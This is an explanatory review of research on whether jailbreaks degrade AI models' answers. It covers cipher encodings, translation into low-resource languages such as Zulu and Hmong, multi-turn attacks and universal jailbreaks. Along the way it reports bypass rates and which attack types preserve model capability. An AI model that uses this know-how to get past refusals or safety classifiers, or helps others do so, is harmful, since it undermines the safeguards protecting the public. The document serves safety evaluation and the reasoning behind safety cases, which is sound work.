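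Chance could also have played a part, because the test is small. Every normal score on it is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests that it has 33 questions. If so, the normal scores of 97.0% and 75.8% are 32 and 25 correct answers, a difference of seven. The drop to 73.2% is still too big to dismiss, since that figure is an average over 28 jailbreaks, but the normal score before the drop could easily be a few points too high.

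#### Longer tasks

In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse requests as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as searching for information and combining the results. On biology research tasks, nine attacks reduced its score by an average of 40%, far more than the model lost on single questions.

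Small losses over many steps could add up to that much. Ten steps that were each 5% less likely to succeed would be enough (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). But the experiment doesn't show that this caused the loss. The attacks were designed for single questions, and adapting them differently might have preserved more ability. Zhu and colleagues also attribute the loss under one attack to its text interfering with the task instructions, which is a different problem from weakened reasoning.

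### Models from other companies

All of these results come from Claude models. Zhu and colleagues expect the general trends to hold for other models, and older measurements on other model families support this. Shi and colleagues tested more than 20 models on ordinary benchmark questions with zero, five or ten words encoded in each. The prompt explained the encoding and contained no jailbreak, and the questions gave the models no reason to refuse. The tests included 500 competition mathematics problems and 285 questions from MMLU, which depends more on knowledge.

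The table compares accuracy with no encoded words and with ten.

| Model | Mathematics | Relative loss | MMLU | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.0 → 84.5 | 13% | 94.4 → 90.5 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.4 → 70.4 | 22% | 92.9 → 90.9 | 2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 76.0 → 36.5 | 52% | 85.5 → 75.1 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 → 15.2 | 73% | 84.6 → 55.4 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 → 3.0 | 91% | 66.0 → 26.7 | 60% |

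As in the Claude experiment, stronger models generally lost less accuracy, and every model lost a larger share of its accuracy in mathematics than on MMLU. The most striking case is DeepSeek-R1, which answered almost as many MMLU questions correctly as before but lost more than a fifth of its accuracy in mathematics. Its main problem therefore can't have been reading the encoding.

Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, also resembles Haiku 4.5. It scored 26.7% on the encoded MMLU questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. After allowing for guesses, it lost about 96% of its ability on MMLU and 91% in mathematics, so the kind of question makes little difference for a model that can hardly use the encoding.

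Some of the gap between mathematics and MMLU may come from how the questions were encoded. The mathematics prompts were about 440 characters long before encoding, compared with 630 for MMLU, so ten encoded words probably made up a larger share of each problem. The procedure also treated anything between two spaces as a word, so it could encode part of a formula, which a model can't reconstruct from context as it could an ordinary word. The mathematics problems also had no answer options to help a model that had only partly understood the question.

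These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. *CryptoX* is more useful for showing that the patterns also occur in models other than Claude.

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) rewrote harmless reasoning problems so that the logic stayed the same but the wording obscured it. Undergraduates solved the original and rewritten versions almost equally well. Models trained to reason, including GPT-5, lost roughly 20% to 30% of their accuracy, and general-purpose models lost 45% to 50%. Nothing in these problems needed decoding, so the losses can't be compared directly with those from a cipher. They do show that a model can read every word of a question and still reason worse because of how it is worded.

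### Why larger models did not help in an earlier study

In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about model size. They compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, for most attacks, the jailbreak tax was about as high in the largest model as in the smaller ones. On WMDP, the attacks that most often got the 405-billion-parameter model to answer also tended to degrade its answers more.

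They found no clear effect of difficulty either. The 70-billion-parameter model's normal accuracy ranged from 93.9% on school mathematics to 44.5% on the hardest of three levels of competition problems. At the hardest level, one attack removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy, and two others removed more than 40%. But the most damaging attack removed an even larger share on the school problems, which should have been the easiest for the model.

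The most important difference from the later study is probably the attacks. None of the eight that Nikolić and colleagues tested was a cipher, and the most damaging ones had a second language model rewrite the request. Rewriting can change or omit a detail. If the bus question no longer gives the departure time, even a perfect reasoner can't work out when the bus arrives. Nikolić and colleagues recognised this risk, and in some versions they told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged, though it may not always have done so.

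An encoding, by contrast, preserves the question for anyone who can decode it. The nine attacks without ciphers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues also inserted the question word for word. Better reading could therefore help a model under all 28 attacks, though it would not help where a rewriting had removed information from the question.

The Llama results in *CryptoX* support this explanation. Shi and colleagues tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter sizes of Llama 3.1, the same family in which Nikolić and colleagues had found no advantage for larger models. When the questions were disguised with an encoding, the larger model lost 34% of its accuracy on MMLU and the smaller one lost 60%. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of Llama. The comparison is imperfect because the models in *CryptoX* had no refusals to overcome.

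The earlier study's choice of models and tests also made an effect of model size harder to detect. On school mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama normally scored 93.9% and the 405-billion-parameter one 95.1%. On WMDP, they scored 79.2% and 82.8%. By these measures, the largest model was hardly more capable than the middle one, despite having almost six times as many parameters. The Claude models differed far more. Their normal scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 64.6% to 92.4%, and they included a configuration that could reason at length.

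The jailbreak tax also leaves out unanswered questions, so it can't register an advantage that consists of answering more of them. Relative degradation can.

The two findings are compatible because the studies compared different tasks. One compared school mathematics with competition mathematics. Both require reasoning, and the harder problems require more of it or more advanced knowledge. Zhu and colleagues compared reasoning with recall. A jailbreak could damage all mathematics about equally and still leave recall mostly intact.

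Nikolić and colleagues tested recall with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, where guessing would have limited the 70-billion-parameter model's loss of accuracy to at most about 68%. Their largest losses, around 90%, were in school mathematics, which has no answer options to guess from.

The evidence is therefore consistent with the claim that more capable models' answers degrade less when an attack leaves the question intact but makes it harder to read, but not when the attack damages the question itself.

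### When the reasoning must stay in code

Most of the scores so far are weak evidence of how well a model reasons inside an encoding, because the model could often decode the question and then think in English. According to Zhu and colleagues' catalogue of attacks, only six of the 19 ciphers also require a disguised reply, and in every case the final answer was a single letter in plain text.

According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) found that models struggle to reason in ciphers they can translate accurately. Such a model could therefore score perfectly on a decoding test and still reason poorly in the cipher.

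Shi and colleagues tested a very mild version of answering in code, in which models had to convert the letter of their chosen option into a number, so that A became 1 and B became 2. This extra step hurt GPT-4o's score more when the model also had to decode words in the question. It lowered the score from 85.5% to 83.9% when the question had no encoded words, and from 75.1% to 65.0% when it had ten.

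The effect did not appear in every model. With the conversion, o1's score fell by less than two points in either case, and Qwen2.5-72B's rose by about two. With only 285 questions, differences of that size could be due to chance. The larger drop for GPT-4o is less likely to be chance, and an earlier version of the same model dropped by more than 15 points.

Experiments that change the language a model reasons in offer a closer parallel to working in a cipher. Many models reason in English by default, even when the question is in another language, but researchers can make them reason in the question's language instead. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that doing this reduces accuracy.

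The loss depends on the language. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested s1, a set of open models trained to reason mainly in English. In languages with plenty of training text, their scores usually stayed within one or two points of normal. The strictest method of controlling which language the models used kept the larger ones in the required language almost 100% of the time, but it produced the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

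*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews this research and reports that models use the requested language much more reliably in their final answer than in the reasoning that leads up to it. It traces this gap to a lack of ability, since models understand which language to use but can't sustain a long chain of reasoning in it, especially if it is a lower-resource language. A cipher is probably a more extreme case, because a model will have seen even less worked reasoning in most ciphers than in a low-resource language.

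## What happens to answers in low-resource languages

Translating a request can lower the quality of the answer, as a cipher can, but errors can enter at more points. Someone who doesn't speak Zulu needs a machine translator to write the request and to read the reply. Either translation may contain mistakes, and the model itself may read or write Zulu badly, so you can't tell from a poor answer alone how well the model knows the language.

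### From English to Zulu and back

Suppose a user asks how to rid a cactus of scale, the small insects that suck a plant's sap. If the translator uses the Zulu word for fish scales or kitchen scales, no model could answer the question the user meant. Even if the translator chooses the correct term, the model may not recognise it, because the little Zulu text in its pretraining data probably included few gardening guides.

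The model then has to find the remedy, which it probably learned from English text, and explain it in Zulu. If its Zulu is weak, it may repeat itself, use the wrong word or leave out a step. Finally, the translator turns the reply into English. A common remedy is to dab the insects with rubbing alcohol, and if that comes back as just "alcohol", the user may use liquor instead.

Souly and colleagues give the example of an accounting question they put to GPT-4 both in English and through Zulu. A company planned to make 10,000 units, each requiring 2.4 hours of labour at $20 an hour. It made 9,000 units, each requiring 2.5 hours at $21 an hour. The question asked for the "direct labor rate variance", which is the extra cost from the higher wage alone. The company paid an extra dollar for each of 22,500 hours (9,000 × 2.5), so the answer is $22,500. GPT-4 got this right in English but answered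 $40,500 through Zulu.

The translation preserved all the numbers, and GPT-4's arithmetic was correct. GPT-4 first compared the actual wage bill with the original budget, but the result was not among the options. It then multiplied the extra labour cost per unit, $4.50, by 9,000 units. This gives the total rise in labour cost, including the extra time each unit took, which is not what the question asked for. The translated reply has "labor cost variable" instead of "variance", so either the translator or GPT-4 evidently lost the technical term, but the English text alone isn't enough to tell which.

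Translating the reply back can also hide a loss of quality. Machine translators tend to produce smooth English, so clumsy or ungrammatical Zulu may look better in translation. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) used an automated judge on replies in their original languages because preliminary experiments showed it was more accurate on these than on translations.

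### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In 2023, Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and the replies back into English. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the bypass rates are a poor guide to current models, but the experiment is still a useful record of how answers fail.

| Language | Bypass | Refusal | Unclear |
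|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

In the eight languages with more training text, such as Italian, Thai and Bengali, no more than 6% of replies were unclear. In the four low-resource languages the average was 43%.

GPT-4 refused only 24 of the 520 requests in Hmong. In Guarani, some of the refusals may have been failures to understand the request, since replies in which GPT-4 said it didn't understand the language counted as refusals. The low bypass rates in these two languages therefore don't mean that GPT-4 was more careful in them.

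Some of the unclear replies were to requests the model could read. In Hmong and Guarani, GPT-4 often named the language or translated the request into English instead of answering it, as Vicuna-7B did in the later test by Nguyen and colleagues. A model that translates a Hmong sentence correctly has understood it but misjudged the task. The unclear rate is therefore only a rough guide to how much of a language a model can read.

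#### Where the 79% comes from

In the experiment's best-known result, 79% of requests got past GPT-4 in at least one of four low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues calculated this rate for a sender who tries all four languages on every request, and no single language reached it.

Requests in the four low-resource languages succeeded 35% of the time on average. If success in each language had been independent, at least one of the four would have worked for 84% of requests (1 − 0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84). The actual figure was slightly lower because the same requests tended to succeed in several languages. Counting a request as successful if it works in at least one language raises the rate for any group of languages. The four high-resource languages reached 11% together, although none exceeded 7% alone.

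The combined figure is a fair estimate of how often a persistent sender could get past GPT-4's refusals at the time. It doesn't measure answer quality, because one usable-looking reply out of four is enough to count as a success, and the sender still has to work out which reply to trust.

Later papers often leave out these details. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes the result as a 79% success rate from simply translating the requests. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) does mention that this rate combines several languages, but gives a rate of over 50% for both Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, when the Gaelic figure was 43%.

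#### How the answers failed

Besides repeating phrases and lapsing into nonsense, GPT-4 sometimes explained a word in the request and ignored the rest, like answering "How do I repot a cactus?" with a definition of a cactus. The model had identified the most distinctive word but apparently not what the user wanted to do.

Misread words are harder to trace to the model. GPT-4 took "script" to mean the script of a play, but the word has more than one meaning in English. Google Translate may have chosen the wrong one, in which case GPT-4 read the translated request correctly. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate whether unclear replies came from mistranslated requests or from GPT-4's weakness in the language.

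Yong and colleagues found many replies coherent and on topic once translated back into English. Even these were less detailed and used simpler vocabulary than replies that another jailbreak had drawn from GPT-4 in English. They suggest this is because GPT-4 writes better in English, which is plausible, but the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways.

### How useful the answers were

Souly and colleagues found GPT-4's replies in Scottish Gaelic generally vacuous or incoherent. Scores in the first version of their paper, from February 2024, show how large the gap can be between avoiding a refusal and giving a useful answer. People rated a sample of replies, mostly from GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the paper converts their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The Gaelic replies averaged 0.16, but a search for refusal phrases scored them at 0.63. In Hmong, the human average was 0.03 and the phrase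 search gave 0.80.

Across all 346 forbidden requests, GPT-4's average StrongREJECT score was 0.10 or less in each of the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues had tested. Refusals, which score zero, are part of the reason. But if GPT-4 answered 43% of the requests in Gaelic, as it did in Yong and colleagues' study, its average score of 0.10 would mean that the answers themselves averaged only about 0.23. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different requests.

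The two studies may still be compatible, because a reply could meet Yong and colleagues' low bar for a bypass but be too vague or inaccurate to use.

#### Evidence from models with no reason to refuse

The same paper has two results that refusals can't explain. One comes from Dolphin, the open model trained not to refuse. Dolphin scored 0.78 on the forbidden requests in plain English and between 0 and 0.04 in the four languages, a loss of about 95% or more. In one Zulu example, it repeated almost the same meaningless sentence over and over.

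On harmless MMLU questions, GPT-4 scored 78% in English and below 50% in both Hmong and Zulu. Guessing would give 25%, so GPT-4 lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The test had only 168 questions, but a drop of nearly 30 points is far too large to be chance. The scores exclude replies that gave no valid answer.

ROT13 lowered GPT-4's score more in the same test, to 35%, a loss of about 80% after correcting for guessing. GPT-4 therefore answered better in a language it knew poorly than in a simple cipher, even though the cipher preserved the question exactly and the translation may not have.

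Souly and colleagues tested only two languages on MMLU because they expected other low-resource languages to have similar effects. The 2023 results give some reason to doubt this, since the share of unclear replies ranged from 12% in Scottish Gaelic to 67% in Hmong.

#### Relevance and the limits of later training

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 malicious requests in many languages and measured the harmful rate (the share of replies with harmful content) and the following rate (the share that follow the request). According to a summary of the results by Lucas and colleagues, the harmful rate rose from 1% in English to about 35% in low-resource languages, while the following rate fell from nearly 100% to about 80%.

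Following a request is a much easier test than MMLU, so a fall of 20 points is less mild than it looks beside the MMLU results. A reply about labour costs counts as following the accounting question even if its figure is wrong. The languages also differed, since this study included Hausa, Igbo and Javanese.

Shen and colleagues then tried to improve other models by training them further on examples of good and bad replies. This made the models safer and better at following instructions in high-resource languages, but made little difference to either in low-resource languages. They concluded that the problem begins in pretraining, because the training data contains too little text in these languages.

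A finding from the review by Lucas and colleagues may help explain why. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second program that scores the first one's replies so that it can learn to produce better ones. In low-resource languages, reward models picked the better of two replies only 49% to 50% of the time, no better than chance, so a model can't learn much from their scores in those languages.

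Lucas and colleagues emphasize culture more, arguing that models refuse reasonable questions about religion or local history because their safety training reflects English-speaking countries. That may well happen, but Shen and colleagues' following rate is weak evidence for it, since they measured it on malicious requests. Lucas and colleagues also say that GPT-5 produces hateful text in Javanese that it refuses to produce in English, and cite the 2024 study for this. GPT-5 did not exist then, so the example isn't evidence of how newer models behave.

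### Mathematics in Chinese, Serbian and Swahili

Nikolić and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax for eight attacks, including translation. The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a jailbroken model loses on the questions it answers. For translation, they chose Chinese, Serbian and Swahili to represent high-, medium- and low-resource languages.

Translation, like some other attacks, cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%. The model normally solved 44.5% of these problems, so after translation it solved fewer than 27% of those it answered. Nikolić and colleagues report this loss for translation overall, not for individual languages, so we can't tell from it how much worse the model did in Swahili than in Chinese.

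The answer to a mathematics problem is usually a number or a short formula, which needs no translation back into English. Clumsy writing also matters less if the final answer is right. Most of the loss must therefore have come from the translation of the question, the model's reading of it or its reasoning.

This happens whether or not the request is forbidden. A student who asks for help with a problem in Swahili faces the same weaknesses in the model's reading and reasoning as someone who translated the problem to get past a refusal, but without the added translation errors.

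### Newer models

Plain translation had become much less effective against commercial models by 2025. Atil and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to six models in ten languages, with no other jailbreak. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to between 3% and 8% of the requests, depending on the language, and Claude Sonnet 4 to between 1.5% and 6%. Neither model showed a clear pattern of giving more unsafe replies in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, the three low-resource languages.

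Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave unsafe replies to 6% of the requests in English and 54% in Bengali. Across models and languages, Atil and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.70 between general accuracy and the share of unsafe replies, so models tended to be less safe in languages where they were less accurate. With ciphers, poor comprehension usually reduced the number of harmful answers. The effect differs here possibly because a model with weak Bengali still understands enough to respond, but not enough to recognise what it should refuse.

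These rates don't measure the quality of the unsafe replies. Atil and colleagues had the judge label some replies as invalid but did not report how many, which makes some results hard to interpret. In Swahili, for example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave unsafe replies to 17% of requests and the 14-billion-parameter version to 39.5%. The smaller model may have refused more often, or it may have been unable to write an answer in Swahili. Atil and colleagues also had no Swahili speaker to check the judge's labels.

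### Four African languages in 2026

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) came closest to separating translation errors from a model's own weakness. Marx and Dunaiski tested Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper appeared in May 2026, but most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

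Marx and Dunaiski first sent 47 translated requests one at a time. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight requests) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). They contrast this with a 2023 result of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Kiswahili, but that comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Lucas and colleagues give an average of 80.92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo when the 2023 researchers combined the translated requests with a malicious instruction. The Kiswahili figure is so close to this average that it probably comes from the same condition.

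Language clearly affected the kind of reply the models gave, including how often they produced nonsense or went off topic. Its effect on the share of harmful replies was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). Marx and Dunaiski conclude that language doesn't determine whether a reply is harmful, but there were so few harmful replies that the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

#### Points and percentages

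In the second experiment, Marx and Dunaiski sent the models machine-translated versions of 55 multi-turn conversations that gradually approach a harmful aim. They then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. The table shows the average share of conversations that ended in a harmful reply.

| Language | Machine translation | Native speakers | Rise in points | Relative rise |
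|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | 21% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 29% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | 2% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 26% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 27% |

For English, the first column is simply the original conversations without translation.

The paper reports the size of the gains inconsistently. The abstract and results give rises of 12.3 percentage points for isiXhosa and 12.7 for isiZulu, but write them with percent signs. The conclusion gives 28.6% and 30.6%, which match neither the percentage-point differences nor the relative increases (26.9% and 25.8%). The introduction gives 312.65% for isiZulu, evidently a misprint for 12.65%. The figures in the table are the safest to use because they agree with the underlying rates.

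#### Translation error or model weakness?

Marx and Dunaiski argue that poor translation explains the lower rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu, because native speakers achieved higher ones. But the rate rose in English too, by 15.3 points, even though there was no translation to improve. People could rephrase a message or change direction after seeing a reply, which isn't possible with a fixed list of messages. The gains in isiXhosa and isiZulu were slightly smaller than the gain in English, so that flexibility could account for all of them.

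The two columns also seem to cover different models. The native speakers talked only to GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok, but the machine-translated averages seem to come from seven models. All five averages match a whole number of conversations out of 385, which is 55 with each of seven models, and three of the five don't match any whole number out of 165, the total for three models. If the first column does cover all seven, it includes Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave the fewest harmful replies. Some of the rise would then come from the difference in models.

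Comparing languages within the same column avoids most of these problems. With machine translation, isiXhosa was 27 points below English and isiZulu was 24 below. With native speakers, the gaps were 30 and 26. If machine translation had been the main cause, the gaps should have narrowed. The native speakers wrote their own messages and read the replies themselves, so neither translation step could explain the gaps that remained.

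The remaining gaps may come from the models' weak grasp of isiXhosa and isiZulu, but this isn't certain either. Results varied widely between individual speakers, from 29% to 79% in isiZulu and from 37% to 74% in isiXhosa, and each of these rates seems to be based on only about 25 to 35 conversations. A different group of speakers might have narrowed or widened the gaps, and the Kiswahili result comes from a single speaker.

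#### Measuring a translation

Marx and Dunaiski also found that languages with better translations had higher rates of harmful replies, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.92. These correlations are less convincing than they seem, because they cover only a handful of languages. Languages that Google translates well are also usually ones that other models handle well, since both depend on how much text is available. The same correlations would therefore appear if the models' weakness in some languages, rather than poor translation, lowered the rate of harmful replies.

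Factors other than the amount of text also affect how models behave in a language. Afrikaans and Kiswahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl by the paper's count, yet the models behaved in Afrikaans almost as they did in English. Afrikaans developed from Dutch and is related to English, so a model can probably apply much of what it learned from Dutch and English.

Marx and Dunaiski rated the translations by translating each one back into English and comparing the result with the original. One of their three measures, BLEU, counts how many words and short phrases the two texts share, so it can give an accurate translation a low score or an inaccurate one a high score. For example, "The plant needs little water" might come back as "The plant doesn't require much watering", which means the same thing but shares few phrases with the original. If it came back as "The little plant needs water",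 it would share every word with the original even though the advice would be wrong.

Translating a prompt back into English can also hide a mistake. If a translator renders "script" as a stage play and then translates that back as "script", the English texts match even though the model received a request about the theatre. Comparing them would miss this kind of error, which may have affected Yong and colleagues' results.

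Marx and Dunaiski kept only translations that scored well above their language's average on all three measures, so ordinary machine translations would probably do worse. The cutoffs also differed by language, with minimum BLEU scores between 0.60 and 0.79.

Harmless questions with known answers would separate translation error from the model's weakness in the language more cleanly. Researchers could ask each question in English, in a native speaker's translation and in a machine translation. The difference in accuracy between the two translations would measure translation error, and the difference between English and the native speaker's version would mostly measure the model's weakness. If the answers were numbers or letters, researchers wouldn't have to translate the replies.

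### Why a language is harder to decode than a cipher

A model that knows a cipher's rule can decode any text, including words it has never seen. No short rule does the same for Zulu, so a model that can read some Zulu words still can't read the ones it hasn't learned.

Extra reasoning should therefore help less with an unfamiliar language than with a cipher. A model that misreads a letter in ROT13 can count through the alphabet again. If it doesn't know the Zulu word for a pest, it can guess from the rest of the sentence or from a related language, but it can't learn the word's meaning by rechecking its work. It could look the word up in a dictionary or use a translation service, if it had access to one, though a translation service would reintroduce the errors described above.

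If a translator drops a detail or mistranslates a word when putting a question into a low-resource language, a better model cannot recover the original meaning, whereas a cipher preserves the whole question.

The losses are also likely to vary more by subject than they do with ciphers. ROT13 works the same way on any subject, although familiar words are easier to decode. A model's knowledge of a language depends on what people have written in it, so it may chat easily in Zulu about food or football but lack the vocabulary of cost accounting, as the labour question suggests. An average score for a language could hide large differences between topics.

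A model that has learned a language well can work with its words directly, as it does in English, without decoding them first. A capable model therefore loses little accuracy in a widely used language, whereas even a familiar cipher may require extra work before the model can start on the question. Low-resource languages lie between these cases because the model has learned only the words that appeared often enough in its training data and has to guess at the rest.

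## Whether defenders can rely on the loss

If disguising a request makes a model's answers worse, a developer might count that loss as protection. The claim would belong in a safety case, which is a developer's evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. Its central claim is that safeguards keep the expected harm below a fixed threshold.

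### How poor answers would enter a safety case

Clymer and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying three quantities:

risk = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate this with and without the model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds. A person's chance of success rises with the time they spend, and safeguards reduce the risk by using up that time. Suppose someone needs ten days with an unrestricted model to reach a certain chance of success. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, they need 30 days to reach the same chance, and many people would give up before then.

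To estimate the delay, the developer pays a red team, people hired to attack its safeguards, to seek answers to a set of forbidden requests. Graders mark each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted model gives. A garbled answer to an encoded request would get a low mark, and the red team would need longer to get the same help. The method counts lost ability as protection only to the extent that the red team's results support it.

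A developer could go further and assume that any jailbreak will degrade the answers. They would have to believe that the loss is large, that it affects the abilities an attacker needs, and that the attacker can't avoid it. The best reason to believe this is that filters already stop many simple attacks, so attackers have to use more complicated ones, which tend to reduce the model's ability more. Haiku 4.5, for example, lost an average of a third of its normal accuracy.

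*Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The loss of ability doesn't fit that definition because it is an unintended side effect, and developers reduce it whenever they make a model better at reading unusual text.

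### The average loss and the smallest loss

A safety case should use the smallest accuracy loss among the attacks that get past a model's safeguards, because attackers can choose which one to use. If ten disguises get through, and nine cut the model's accuracy by 40% while the tenth doesn't reduce it, the average loss is 36%, but an attacker who uses the tenth loses no accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues' published averages for the Claude models don't provide that figure, because they cover every attack, whether or not the safeguards would have stopped it. The strongest attack they tested barely reduced accuracy on question answering.

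Even a correct figure for the smallest loss would soon be out of date. Someone may find an attack that degrades the answers less, and the developer's next model will probably read disguised text better than the current one. A safety case that relied on Haiku's losses would not hold for Opus 4.6.

### Which abilities the loss affects

A large average loss can leave simple requests almost unaffected. Even if a model's accuracy on one-line factual questions falls from 90% in plain English to 60% in a cipher, a person with only one question is still more likely than not to get a correct answer. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is difficult to justify when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm.

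A percentage loss is also a poor measure of the risk a model adds, because that risk depends on what people could do without the model. A very capable model can lose a good deal of its answer quality and still be more helpful than any other source. If the same information is already easy to find, even a perfect answer adds little risk.

#### Long tasks

The case for relying on the loss looks strongest for long tasks, such as the biology research tasks on which Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 40% for Opus 4.6.

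A jailbreak caused almost no loss of performance in OpenAI's test of long cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign. OpenAI tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the report's three models, solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

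With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first, and never after OpenAI strengthened them. The jailbreak itself took away less than one percentage point, so nearly all the protection came from the safeguards.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu and colleagues averaged nine attacks that people had designed for single questions, while OpenAI picked the best attack from a very large search. The tasks also differed, and OpenAI didn't specify in its description whether its attack used an encoding. Still, a developer who saw only the 40% average could badly overestimate how much ability an attacker would lose.

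#### When every step needs its own jailbreak

OpenAI does count on lost ability in one case, its analysis of cyber threats, which assumes that serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if each turn needed a separate jailbreak, the model would do the task worse and the attacker's costs would grow exponentially.

How quickly an attacker's effort grows with the length of a task depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each of 50 turns gets through 80% of the time. If one failure ends the whole attempt, the chance of finishing is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. If the attacker can repeat the failed turn, the task takes about 63 tries on average (50 / 0.8). Effort therefore grows exponentially only if the developer penalizes failures, for example by closing accounts. Otherwise, it grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

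### Trying again

Someone who gets a refusal or a bad answer can try a different approach. In the 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues, no single attack got past GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 on all 32 requests, but at least one attack worked for every request. Those figures count bypasses, whether or not the answers were useful. Trying again can also improve the answers, but how much depends on whether the person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

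Suppose a model answers a disguised yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and someone asks the question three times. If the errors are independent, at least one answer will be right 94% of the time, which helps a person who can recognise the right answer. Anyone else has to go with the majority, which raises accuracy only from 60% to 65%.

The errors may also not be independent. If a model misreads "south" as "north" every time it sees the encoded word, asking again won't correct the error, and three matching answers will make it more convincing.

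Lost ability is therefore a greater obstacle for amateurs than for experts, which is somewhat reassuring because Clymer and colleagues' safety case is about amateurs. Anthropic makes a similar allowance in its 2026 draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One of the scale's four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow. A jailbreak scores lower on this criterion if only some of its outputs work and it takes an expert to pick them out, since the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was meant to replace.

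Expertise matters less when the result of a task is easy to test. A person who can't read code can still see whether a program runs, but someone who follows bad advice about a cactus may not find out until the plant dies months later. The protection provided by the same loss of accuracy could therefore vary by field.

#### When a wrong answer adds danger

A wrong answer can still be dangerous. Someone who follows faulty instructions for a hazardous job could injure themselves or people nearby, and if the instructions are fluent, they have little reason to stop. The risk formula omits these injuries because it includes only damage from successful attempts. A developer who treats every degraded answer as a reduction in harm would also overlook them.

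The loss still has some value to defenders, because it probably wastes some people's time and makes others give up. But the size of the effect depends on the attack, the task and the person, and a developer can't control which combination will occur.

### The recommendation against counting on it

Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for the most advanced models "should not rely on a meaningful capability degradation from jailbreaks". They add that a risk assessment should not assume any lost ability unless the developer has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task.

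They list three main limits to their evidence:

- They tested only Claude models.
- They used harmless biology questions in place of harmful requests and assumed that the losses would be similar.
- Most of their jailbreaks do not defeat the classifiers that Anthropic currently uses. (A classifier here is a separate program that labels a request or reply as safe or unsafe.)

Testing with harmless questions could have understated the losses. A model that answers a harmless question fully might give a vague or partial answer to a dangerous one, even after a jailbreak stops it from refusing outright.

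To rely on the loss, a developer needs evidence that every attack likely to get through will degrade the answers. One effective attack with little loss would disprove this, so it matters less for the recommendation that most of the attacks fail against current classifiers.

There is now also some evidence about an OpenAI model, so the restriction to Claude is less of a problem. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards before release and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round. According to OpenAI's report, these often took only hours to develop and "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public benchmarks. The testers had help that real attackers would lack, including live feedback from the safeguards, so their development times are a poor guide to how long an outsider would need. That help has little bearing on how well the model performed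 once jailbroken. OpenAI worked to fix the specific weaknesses before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

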